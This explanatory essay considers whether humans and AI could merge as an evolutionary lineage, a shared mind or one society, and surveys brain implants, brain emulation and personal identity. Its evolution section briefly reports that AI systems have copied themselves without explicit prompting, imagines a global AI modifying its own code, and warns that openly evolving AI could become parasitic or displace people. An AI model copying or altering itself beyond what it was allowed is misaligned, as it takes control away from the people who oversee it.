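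An outside rule can therefore hold together partners that would otherwise separate. The experiment does not show that they would stay together without the rule. Rainey relies for that on mathematical models in which the partners evolve ways of correcting the mix themselves and no longer need the rule.

### Inherited devices and a global AI

Rainey suggests that for humans the scaffold could be a law, for example one requiring everyone to carry an AI device and every child to receive a new one with a copy of what the parents' devices have learnt. This wouldn't require adding anything to human genes. Children would resemble their parents, their devices would resemble their parents' devices, and combinations of person and device that did well would leave more combinations like themselves. At first only the device would depend on its owner, but Rainey expects selection to make the owner dependent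 too. He thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does with mitochondria, and he worries that a state or religious group might tamper with what the devices pass on.

Parents can also leave their children a hammer, which might affect whether the children survive. Rainey replies that a hammer can hardly learn from its user or respond in real time, so the two cannot adapt to each other quickly.

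His proposal has a problem with heredity. AI assistants get most of their abilities from companies that may update every copy within the same week, while a human generation takes decades. If all families' devices receive the same update, the devices become more alike, leaving little variation for selection to act on. For selection to work, the law would have to protect the differences between families' devices, and those differences would have to affect how many children people had.

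In September 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a larger version of the idea in the journal PNAS. They argued that humans and AI could come to function as one evolutionary individual, with selection acting on the whole. Their opening paragraphs, reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), describe an AI embedded in societies across the globe that advises and mediates, and probably modifies its own code, but does not copy itself. In such a future, people could supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub, according to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025). As early signs, Rainey and Hochberg point to AI's influence on people's choice of partner, career and education, to people's growing dependence on AI, and to the loop in which people train AI and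 AI changes how people behave. Hochberg says the change would not necessarily be threatening, because many of life's earlier transitions also took some autonomy from the parts and led to more stable forms of organisation.

All of these are signs of dependence, not of joint reproduction. Selection needs a population, and a single planet-wide AI would have no rivals or offspring. Bownds takes the argument to be about competition between cultures, each combined with its own AI, which would provide rivals but still no offspring.

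### Parts that a lineage makes for itself

The comparison with the complex cell is also inexact because the two microbes that merged to form it came from separate lineages, whereas people made AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) therefore examines what can happen to things that a lineage produces from within.

Most things that a lineage makes remain its parts or products. When a cell duplicates a gene, the copy may take on a new job, but it is still a gene of that cell. Language has reshaped human evolution, yet it exists only because people go on using it. Occasionally a part starts to evolve as a lineage of its own, as certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have done by spreading from one animal to another at their hosts' expense. In a third outcome, which Rainey calls an autogenic transition, something that a lineage has made becomes a dependable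 part of what parents pass to offspring, so that the enlarged whole reproduces. In laboratory microbes, for example, mutant cells that exploited their group could, under the right conditions, become the cells from which new groups grew.

Rainey considers three routes by which AI might join with humans in this way. In one, AI remains infrastructure that people retrain and extend but that never reproduces, roughly like current language models. It could still change human evolution by affecting who has children. If institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI, the people and the AI would be very close to forming a unit, but only the people would have descendants. Because the composite does not reproduce, Rainey places it largely outside full evolutionary individuality. By that standard, the global AI that he and Hochberg described in 2025 would not be enough.

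Another route is for AI systems to copy themselves, vary and evolve, and then enter into partnership with people much as the two microbes did. The composite would reproduce if the two lines of descent became tied together, but this may not happen. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry, in an abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguish AI that humans breed, by controlling which versions reproduce, from AI that evolves in the open. They warn that selfish copying in the open reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, although that ability did not evolve. An AI lineage that lived at people's expense would resemble a transmissible cancer more than a mitochondrion, and if it displaced people altogether, the result would be succession.

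The remaining route is the inherited device, where the combination of human and AI has parents and offspring and so does reproduce as a unit. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He thinks something similar could happen to businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a portable AI held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, its owners could copy it to a new site, where it would recruit staff and form a firm that resembled its parent. The market would then favour firms that left the most offspring, and Rainey expects these firms to choose and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

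Humans would not necessarily control a composite that reproduced. The bacterium and the archaeon did not end up with equal control of the cell, and Rainey warns that selection on a composite does not depend on which part made the other. Humans might become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that Rainey is setting out how to recognise such a transition, not predicting that one will happen.

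### Tests for minds and societies

Whether the parts share memory, control and experience is a better test of merged minds than whether they reproduce together. A honeybee colony, for example, reproduces as a unit, but each bee has its own brain.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, gives a fairly precise account of the first two. Shi asks whether a human and an AI jointly maintain representations, such as a record of some event, in a way that meets four conditions. Each side has to influence how the other handles the representation. The representation has to last beyond the immediate exchange, and it has to be available for different purposes, such as remembering, planning and judging. When it proves wrong, correcting it has to change what happens later. The representation must also remain subject to the person's own goals and judgement.

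Suppose a woman's AI assistant keeps a record of her father's last illness. The record is a diary if she only looks up dates in it, but it is much closer to being part of her memory if her recollections keep changing it and it changes how she remembers the illness and what she decides about her own health.

Shi sorts human–AI relations into five levels: instrument, scaffold, recurrent coupling, partly shared information, and full integration. Instruments and scaffolds are common today and recurrent coupling is emerging, but nobody has demonstrated full integration. Even full integration would not settle whether a brain and a machine share an experience, because nobody knows how to measure that.

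A society of humans and machines counts as merged if neither could run it alone. *Human societal development*, by Yohay Carmel, considers whether human society is becoming a higher-level individual. Its criteria are size, specialised roles, and inseparability, which means that the members cannot survive apart from the whole. Humans and machines are arguably inseparable in modern cities already, since the cities could not feed themselves for long without computers, and the computers need people to build, power and repair them.

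Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects that a society can become interdependent without becoming an evolutionary individual. Drawing on the biologist Daniel McShea, Nejad Kourki argues that societies mostly persist or grow and seldom reproduce. An aspen can crowd out its rivals by spreading across a hillside, but such growth does not build complex adaptations as repeated reproduction does. This is a good reason not to call a society a lineage, but it does not rule out that humans and machines could form one society, which might last for a million years without producing another.

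### Five hard cases

The three tests can disagree because they measure different ties. Shi notes that a group can become an evolutionary individual without becoming a single mind, and minds can become more integrated without producing a new unit of selection. A union that passes any one of the tests is a merger of some kind if it has a human part or continues a human mind.

| Case | One lineage? | One mind? | One society? |
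|---|---|---|---|
| A person who follows a phone's advice all day | No, unless children inherit what the phone has learnt | Not by a strict test, perhaps by a looser one | Only partly, since the phone needs people more than its owner needs it |
| A patient with a brain implant | No, since children are born without it | Perhaps, if the implant takes part in remembering or deciding | No, since society could manage without it |
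| An emulation with no body | No joint lineage, though its copies could form one of their own | Yes, but wholly in the machine | Only while it and people need each other |
| A machine raised on human culture | No | No | Only while it and people need each other |
| A colony run by AI for human passengers | Only if it founds other colonies like itself | No | Only if the AI also needs the passengers |

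**The phone.** Shi observes that a navigation system can become indispensable while remaining an external support. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, use a looser standard, under which a person and a chatbot are one individual if the pair carries information from its past into its future as a unit. They modelled a person who can either study the surroundings, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. In the model, the pair could form one individual. In the scenario behind it, the person gradually loses the ability to deal with the world directly while the chatbot keeps learning, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold compare to parasitism. The simulation reduces the person's knowledge to two states, good or limited, so it shows that a pair could meet the standard but not that any real user does. As for lineage, parents sometimes hand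 down phones with their apps and data, but people don't need phones to have children.

Following Aas and Wasserman, *Consent in flux* treats an implant as a tool if the patient operates it with conscious effort, so that removing it is like replacing a faulty keyboard. If the patient controls it directly and feels sensations through it, it may become part of the body. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* reports that some patients wept when they had to give up an implant, saying "I lost myself". Their distress is evidence that the implant had become part of how they saw themselves, but not that it held any of their memories. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* reports that, on many accounts, an implant and the AI that runs it become part of the person in a strict sense, like any other organ. But an organ such as a kidney can be part of a person without being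 part of the mind. An implant that stored memories or weighed choices would have a much better claim to be part of the mind than one that only moves a cursor, as a hand would.

An emulation would have one memory and one centre of control but no biological part, so it would not be a hybrid. It counts as a merger because it continues a human mind. If it copied itself and the copies came to differ, they could form a lineage descended from a human being, roughly as a transmissible tumour descends from a dog. People would no longer have any part in the lineage's reproduction. An emulation that relied on human technicians would still share a society with them until robots took over the maintenance.

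Language models already learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a later machine might grow up among people as a child does. It could know a great deal about grief without having anyone's memory of a particular death. If such machines replaced people, this would be succession rather than a merger, however much human culture they kept. Moravec thought of them as humanity's children, and someone who values culture above individual minds might have reason to welcome the change.

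Suppose an AI steers a colony ship, grows the food and settles disputes, while two thousand passengers live in comfort. If the passengers depend on the AI but it doesn't need them, the colony fails the test for a merged society, however kindly the AI treats them. Even mitochondria supply energy that the cell needs. The colony would pass if the passengers made repairs that no robot on board could make.

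Yet such colonies might pass the lineage test better than any society on Earth. Groups on Earth constantly exchange members and ideas, so it is hard to say which descends from which. Colonies several light-years apart would exchange very few people, although ideas could still travel by radio. If each colony sent out ships with a copy of its AI and some of its young people, the new colonies would resemble their parents, and the distance between stars would keep them separate, as the spacing of the reeds does for the mats. If a colony took 500 years to found another, a million years would allow 2,000 generations, about as many as humans have had in the past 50,000 years. Selection would favour whichever arrangement founded the most colonies, whether or not the people living in those colonies had any say in running them.

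## What the transition would require of technology

Before a human mind could share its thinking with a machine, or move into one, engineers would have to greatly improve brain-computer interfaces, brain emulation, or both. Interfaces would have to carry much more information than they do now, in both directions. Emulation would need a copy of a person's whole brain, accurate enough to work when a computer ran it. Gradually replacing the brain with a machine would need both technologies. So far, interfaces help a small number of paralysed people to speak, type and move cursors, and the largest nervous system mapped in full is a fruit fly's.

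### Reading the brain with electrodes

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode must lie very close to a neuron to pick up its spikes, so the fastest interfaces require brain surgery. The patient tries to speak or move, and a computer learns which patterns of spikes go with which sounds or movements.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He was paralysed, and his speech was very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.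 Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. His carers need about 20 minutes a day to set it up, partly because wires run from the electrodes out through his skin.

The computer got 53 per cent of his sentences right, meaning they were exactly what he had tried to say. He called 26 per cent mostly correct, including "very decision because you will see so many jokes", and fixed another 13 per cent himself.

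*Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a trial in which two other paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers. Ten fingers with three movements each give thirty signals, enough for the alphabet and basic punctuation.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, puts its whole device under the skin and sends the data out wirelessly. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Some threads slipped out of place in the first patient. After Neuralink changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 patients, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own posts. By late November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial,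 a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

A rival company, Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman in her sixties, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone in words of her own choosing. The company has not said how fast she can communicate. Its device is also wireless, with more than 400 electrodes, and the trial will take ten patients, according to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people have received an implanted interface in clinical trials across all companies and universities.

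The table gives the speeds, counting five characters to a word.

| Interface | People | Words a minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant in everyday use (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 | User rated about 8% of sentences incorrect |
| Same implant, copying sentences silently | 1 | 50 | 3.5% of words |
| Same implant, copying sentences aloud | 1 | 31 | Under 1% of words |
| Attempted typing (The Brighter Side of News) | 2 | 22 and 9 | 1.6% of words for the faster user |
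| Attempted typing with Neuralink (Tesla Mag) | Not stated | Up to 40 | Not stated |

Healthy people type about 36 words a minute on a phone and speak about 160 in conversation, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The speech implant is therefore faster than typing on a phone and about a third as fast as speaking. An earlier trial had already reached 78 words a minute, though with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, so recent progress has been more in accuracy and in use without a research team than in speed.

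Speech, reading and cursor control can be roughly compared in bits per second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of it in advance. At that rate, the speech implant transmits about 5 bits a second, conversation about 13, and silent reading, at about 240 words a minute, about 20. Cursor control falls in the same range, although researchers measure it differently, by how quickly someone can select targets. The man with ALS managed 2.9 bits a second. A healthy person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, and several of Neuralink's participants have matched that. The senses take in far more. By the figure Moravec used, each retina sends the brain about ten million signals a second, but a reader extracts only about 20 bits of text a second from them.

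These implants restore an ability without extending it. One reason to expect this to continue is that they pick up the brain's commands to muscles, which run at the speed of muscles. A perfect speech implant would let a healthy person communicate with a computer about as fast as they can talk. Going much faster would require reading thoughts before they became words or movements. Paradromics has found distinct patterns of brain activity for speech that its participant only imagines, but imagined speech still consists of words, one after another.

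Thoughts also involve much more of the brain than an electrode array can cover. A thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it, according to *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a company developing an alternative. Even that figure is generous, because a thousand electrodes that each picked up one neuron would cover about one neuron in 86 million.

### Reading it from outside

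Sensors on the scalp need no surgery, but bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals. Aleph argues that adding millions of sensors would not make the readings sharper, because the electric and magnetic fields blur together before reaching them.

Several companies are trying ultrasound instead. Active neurons draw more blood, and sound waves bounce off the moving red blood cells, so a scanner can map neural activity from blood flow. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the resolution at about 100 micrometres. A cube of human cortex that wide contains roughly sixteen neurons. But blood flow responds one to two seconds after the neurons do, and a person in conversation says three to five words in that time. Faster electronics cannot remove this delay, because it comes from the blood vessels.

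The best-funded of these companies is Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from Altman, OpenAI and others but has not said what it will sell. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that the company leans towards implanting hardware under the skull, because bone distorts ultrasound, and that solid results are realistically more than a decade away. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech, which grew out of the same non-profit group as Merge Labs, has raised $13.5 million for a wearable device with no implant and will license its chips from another ultrasound firm. Its founder, Will Biederman, now says that nobody really wants a hole in the head, although he designed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its first implants.

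Before the group split in two, its researchers had detected brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed ultrasound image of a living person's brain, taken through an intact skull. The image shows blood vessels, so it demonstrates that ultrasound can get through the skull, but not whether anyone can decode a thought from it.

### Writing to the brain

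A merger of minds would also require writing information into the brain, which is much harder than reading it. Reading can succeed with a small sample of neurons. Many neurons take part in producing each speech sound, so 256 electrodes pick up enough of the pattern for a language model to fill in the rest. To give someone a particular memory, a device would have to make the right neurons fire at the right moments, and its designers would have to know which neurons those were in that person's brain.

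Researchers can do something like this in mice with optogenetics. They insert genes that make chosen neurons respond to light, then switch those neurons on or off with flashes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this unworkable in people at present because doctors cannot deliver the genes precisely or get light safely into deep regions of the brain. The methods doctors use now, such as magnetic pulses through the scalp or electrodes deep in the brain, act on large groups of neurons at once.

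Focused ultrasound can reach deep regions of the brain without electrodes, but at best its focus is a few millimetres wide. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 16,000 neurons, so a spot three millimetres across would contain more than 200,000. Stimulation this coarse can still change what a person wants. Avvenire describes an experiment in which a single 20-minute session, aimed at a part of the brain involved in reward, reduced drug cravings in people with severe opioid addiction for up to 90 days. Knutsson reports in *China's ultrasound brain tech race heats up* that the Chinese company Gestala is starting with chronic pain and leaving brain reading for later. Such treatments alter a mood or an appetite, but they could not convey a specific fact.

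Artificial vision comes closest to sending content into the brain. Neuralink has designed an implant called Blindsight for people who are completely blind. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that the implant was awaiting approval in January 2026 and that Musk expected low-resolution images at first. Ultrasound systems that both read from and write to the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage, in Zhang's assessment. Kurzweil's layers of virtual neurons in the cloud would have to exchange signals with individual cells across much of the cortex. The success of implants at moving cursors is weak evidence that anyone will achieve this by 2045.

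### Copying a brain

An emulation avoids the problem of connecting to living tissue, because its makers work from a dead brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing, because it would work in the same way as her brain.

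Copying a brain into a machine would begin with preserving it. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that fix its structure. This cannot be undone, so the person is dead by then, but a fixed brain can be stored for a long time to await better equipment. Another approach, covered in *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), is to freeze the brain in liquid nitrogen. Either method has to preserve everything that made the brain work, and neuroscientists do not yet know what that includes.

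The next step is scanning. A machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.

Modellers then give each neuron an equation. In one of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the cell's voltage V follows τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + I, where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the combined effect of the incoming signals, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and resets. A computer solves these equations for all the cells together, thousands of times per simulated second. The model also needs a body, real or virtual, so that its actions change what it senses.

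| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to single synapses | Simulations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, first in 1986 | Crawling and simple responses |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | All | Feeding, grooming, finding the source of an odour |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Networks of human size with estimated wiring |

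In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research centre published a map of the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*). The map contains about 125 million connections and took roughly a decade, according to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The article's title refers to programmers who connected a simulation of the network to the video game DOOM. The programmers chose which neurons would fire the gun, so the result does not mean that a digital fly had learnt to play.

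Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the original worm map and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's. A total of $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron. The price has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, and at that pace it would take another seventy to reach one cent.

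Scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes running in parallel. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. In one mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the reconstruction of each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected neurons. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would occupy 150 million people for a year.

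New methods could change these numbers quickly. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. It can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. The non-profit laboratory E11 Bio (2024) estimated that correcting one map of a mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, over 95 per cent of the project's cost. It has since marked neurons with combinations of 18 proteins so that software can recognise two distant fragments as the same cell, which made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Newer AI tracing methods have cut key errors at least tenfold.

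Running the finished model looks like the easiest step. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If a human neuron needs no more, a whole brain would take between 26 and 340 quadrillion operations a second, thousands of times Moravec's estimate of 10 trillion. But the memory would fit on 4,500 to 9,000 of the best graphics processors of 2025, and AI companies run clusters many times that size. Moving data between the processors fast enough would be harder than providing the memory.

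A Chinese group has run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 older processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It estimated the connections statistically from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so the network did not reproduce any actual person's wiring. Computers of about the right size therefore exist, but this does not mean that emulation is close, because there is no accurate model of a brain to run on them.

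### Why a wiring map does not give behaviour

Scientists have had a map of the roundworm's neural wiring for forty years, but nobody has fully emulated a worm. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often took routes that the map did not predict. Neurons also release chemicals that act on cells beyond their neighbours, and a diagram of synapses does not show these signals.

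Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu's group built a model of the fly's brain directly from its wiring, with only one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. Of the model's 164 predictions that were checked against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were right.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept Shiu's settings but extended the model to 172,433 cells of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They connected it to a simulated body through two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Without any training, the network steered the body around walls to 95 per cent of the odour sources in the test arenas. The success rate fell to 18 per cent when they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and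 to 2 per cent when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. Much of this behaviour comes from the wiring, provided that the network has a body to control.

Outside the body, the team also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and only seven worked as they do in the animal. Some of the failures are easy to trace. In a fly, an electrical junction links the neuron that triggers an escape jump to a leg-muscle neuron. The map omits this junction, and the simulated muscle neuron responded only after the team added it by hand. In the fly's memory centre, between 5 and 10 per cent of cells normally respond to an odour, but in the model 68 per cent did until the team cut one class of connection to 15 per cent of its strength. The software that infers each neuron's chemistry from its image had also misclassified one important inhibitory cell as excitatory.

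Researchers could recognise these errors in the fly because they had decades of experiments to compare with, but they have no such check for a human brain. Surgeons can record from about a hundred neurons at once with a single probe, usually for less than half an hour, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible. Matching a model to a few recordings would not be enough, because many different settings of the model can produce the same activity. Zanichelli's group proposes studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, and then applying those rules to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it relies on the same rules holding in people.

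In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had put a complete fly emulation into a virtual body and said it would emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The code it released then contained a brain model based on Shiu's work but not the connection to the body. The plan for a mouse is very hard to believe, because no one has mapped more than a cubic millimetre of mouse brain at this resolution, and projects now under way expect to need five years to map ten.

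### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Gradual replacement combines the hardest parts of both routes. A neuron in the human cortex has about 10,000 synapses, so Moravec's clump of 100 neurons receives around a million connections, most of them from cells outside the clump. A device replacing the clump would have to detect the signals arriving at each connection and send its own signals to about as many synapses elsewhere. The clump is much smaller than a grain of sand, but it has roughly a thousand times as many incoming connections as Neuralink's implant has electrodes. The whole brain contains 860 million such clumps, so the robot surgeon would take 27 years to replace them all at a rate of one per second without a break.

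The surgeon would also have to cut through living tissue to reach the deeper clumps without damaging those above, while the rest of the brain kept learning and rewiring itself. Each replacement would have to learn too, or the patient's memory would gradually become fixed as more clumps were replaced.

Gradual replacement does have one advantage over scanning a dead brain. The surgeon could record a clump of neurons at work and adjust the model until it behaved the same way. A preserved brain lacks this information about living activity. If engineers ever gained access to every neuron in a living brain, gradual replacement might produce a more faithful copy than scanning.

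Living brains can accept foreign parts. Stanford researchers raised mice with part of the brain missing and filled the gap with human neurons, producing brains that were nearly half human (Landymore, 2026, *Scientists Unleash Franken-Mice With Brains That Are Nearly Half Human*). The transplanted tissue formed working networks (Cara, 2026, *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*). But those neurons were alive and could grow their own connections. Engineers would have to make every connection for an electronic part, which would also have to take over work that an adult's neurons were already doing.

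### Lasting for centuries

No current interface lasts nearly as long as space travel would require. One person with late-stage ALS used an implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. Even if each device lasted ten years, a traveller on a 425-year voyage would need more than forty operations, and their brain would still wear out long before the end. A lasting hybrid would require a way to stop the brain from ageing, as well as the means of repair that any starship would need.

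An emulation would be far easier to keep. On the memory estimates above, the running model would be about a million times smaller than the scan it was built from, so backup copies would be cheap. Its owners would still have to move it to new hardware. If they did this every ten years, and each move had a one in a thousand chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one hidden fault would be about 10 per cent after a thousand years and 63 per cent after ten thousand. Keeping old versions would help only if someone could tell which one was correct.

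An emulated mind might not stay healthy for that long even on perfect hardware. A living brain constantly adjusts itself to keep its activity from dying away or running out of control. In Minnick and colleagues' unadjusted fly network, a faint odour switched on most of the cells in the memory centre, and they stayed on after the odour had gone. In an emulated person, a fault like that might resemble a seizure that never ended. Slower errors in the learning rules could build up over decades before anyone noticed. Models of the worm's neural activity can predict it for about 20 seconds, so nobody has tested a brain model over anything like a lifetime.

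### What is likely to arrive first

AI is far ahead of both routes. Hundreds of millions of people use it every week, and AI systems write software and prove new theorems, while about a hundred patients have an implant. Part of the reason is that far more effort goes into AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, whereas the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. AI developers can also test a new system thousands of times in a day, while Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and then needed almost three years to get permission for a pivotal trial.

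Capable AI has therefore come first, and interfaces that restore speech and movement will probably be the next to reach ordinary use. The order after that is less certain. Emulation could arrive before an interface that gives healthy people much more than a keyboard does, because scanning a preserved brain does not depend on writing to living neurons. So uploading need not develop from steadily richer interfaces, although people often assume it will.

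Copying a particular person's brain does not look close at the present pace. Stanford plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that its scientists will spend five years collecting, but there are doubts about whether it will be feasible or useful, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a model based on a primate's wiring ten years away. Even if both models were finished on schedule, neither would be a copy of a particular person.

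Many people who expect a merger soon believe that AI will develop the missing technology, and there is some evidence for this. AI tracing accounts for much of the fall in the cost of maps, a newer type of neural network made the speech implant more accurate, and Minnick and colleagues used the AI model Claude for their code. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink has trained its decoders on 50,000 hours of recordings, and that a model built for one participant beat another participant's own decoder after the company retrained 1 per cent of the model. Simulation is also getting cheaper, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly network of 166,700 neurons that runs on a single chip.

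How far AI can speed things up depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. When correcting errors by hand took 95 per cent of a mapping budget, software that did it for nothing could cut the total twentyfold. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI has already brought the cost of correction down to about the same level as the imaging. Eliminating the remaining correction cost would only halve the total, and any further saving would have to come from faster microscopes and cheaper laboratories. AI could design those too, but people or machines would still have to build them. Biology also limits the pace, since finding out whether an implant is safe for thirty years takes about thirty years, unless researchers can find a quicker test that regulators trust.

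These delays make it unwise to expect a sudden advance in AI to produce uploading within months. Uploading could still arrive within a few decades, and an AI that could run thousands of experiments in parallel might shorten that considerably.

If AI does supply the technology, an AI good enough to work out how to emulate a human brain must exist before the first emulation. That order is compatible with Wiley's crew of computerised minds, which only requires emulation to arrive before starships. People who want to merge to keep up with AI are in a worse position, because they would have to get through the years when AI was already that capable and they were not. They would also depend on the AI, and on whoever controlled it, for the technology.

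## Whether a merged person survives and is conscious

Someone who moves into a machine has a future there only if the mind in the machine is theirs and is conscious, meaning that seeing red or stubbing a toe feels like something to it. The philosopher David Chalmers treats these as separate questions in *Mind Uploading* (2014). A perfect upload of a woman might be like her identical twin, who is conscious but is a different person. It might also be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experiences.

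### What makes someone the same person

In *The unimportance of identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit observes that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball. Similarly, a perfect emulation would be exactly like the person it came from, but whether it would be that person or a second person depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

On one account, a person is a living human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives a strong argument for this. The animal sitting in a reader's chair has a working brain and seems to think. If the reader were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and neither could tell which one it was. The usual objection is that if surgeons moved Ann's brain into Beth's empty skull, most people would expect Ann to wake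 up in Beth's body. On the animal account, Beth would have a new brain and Ann would still be in her original body, without a brain.

On the psychological account, a person continues as whoever inherits their memories, beliefs and character through the right kind of causal chain. The links can be indirect. An old woman who remembers her career as a lawyer, but not the library fine she paid as a student, is still the same person as the student because the lawyer remembered the fine. Most philosophers who have written about the question since the early twentieth century have held some version of this account. Moravec calls his version pattern identity. He writes that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly".

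Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, argued that once we know how much of a person's body and psychology carries over, there is no further fact to discover. Whether to call the result the same person may be only a choice of words. He rejected the common belief in a soul or Ego, a separate thing that must either survive or not.

In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological account of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. Another 12 per cent believed in the kind of further fact that Parfit denied.

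### Three ways into a machine

In the 1989 version of Moravec's story, a robot surgeon replaces the patient's brain while the patient stays awake. At the end, the surgeon lifts its hand out of the empty skull, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes in a new one. On the animal account, the patient is the animal that died on the table. If the surgeon had put chips inside the skull and kept the body alive, the animal might have survived with an artificial brain, much as it could with an artificial heart.

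On the psychological account, the patient survives. Chalmers defends this by imagining Dave, whose doctors replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months. Dave is surely still Dave after one month, and he is the same person after two months as after one. Repeating this step a hundred times implies that he is still Dave when he has no neurons left. Anyone who denies this seems to have to say that Dave stopped existing in a particular month because 1 per cent of his brain was replaced, and, if the doctors work more slowly, that replacing a single neuron can end his existence.

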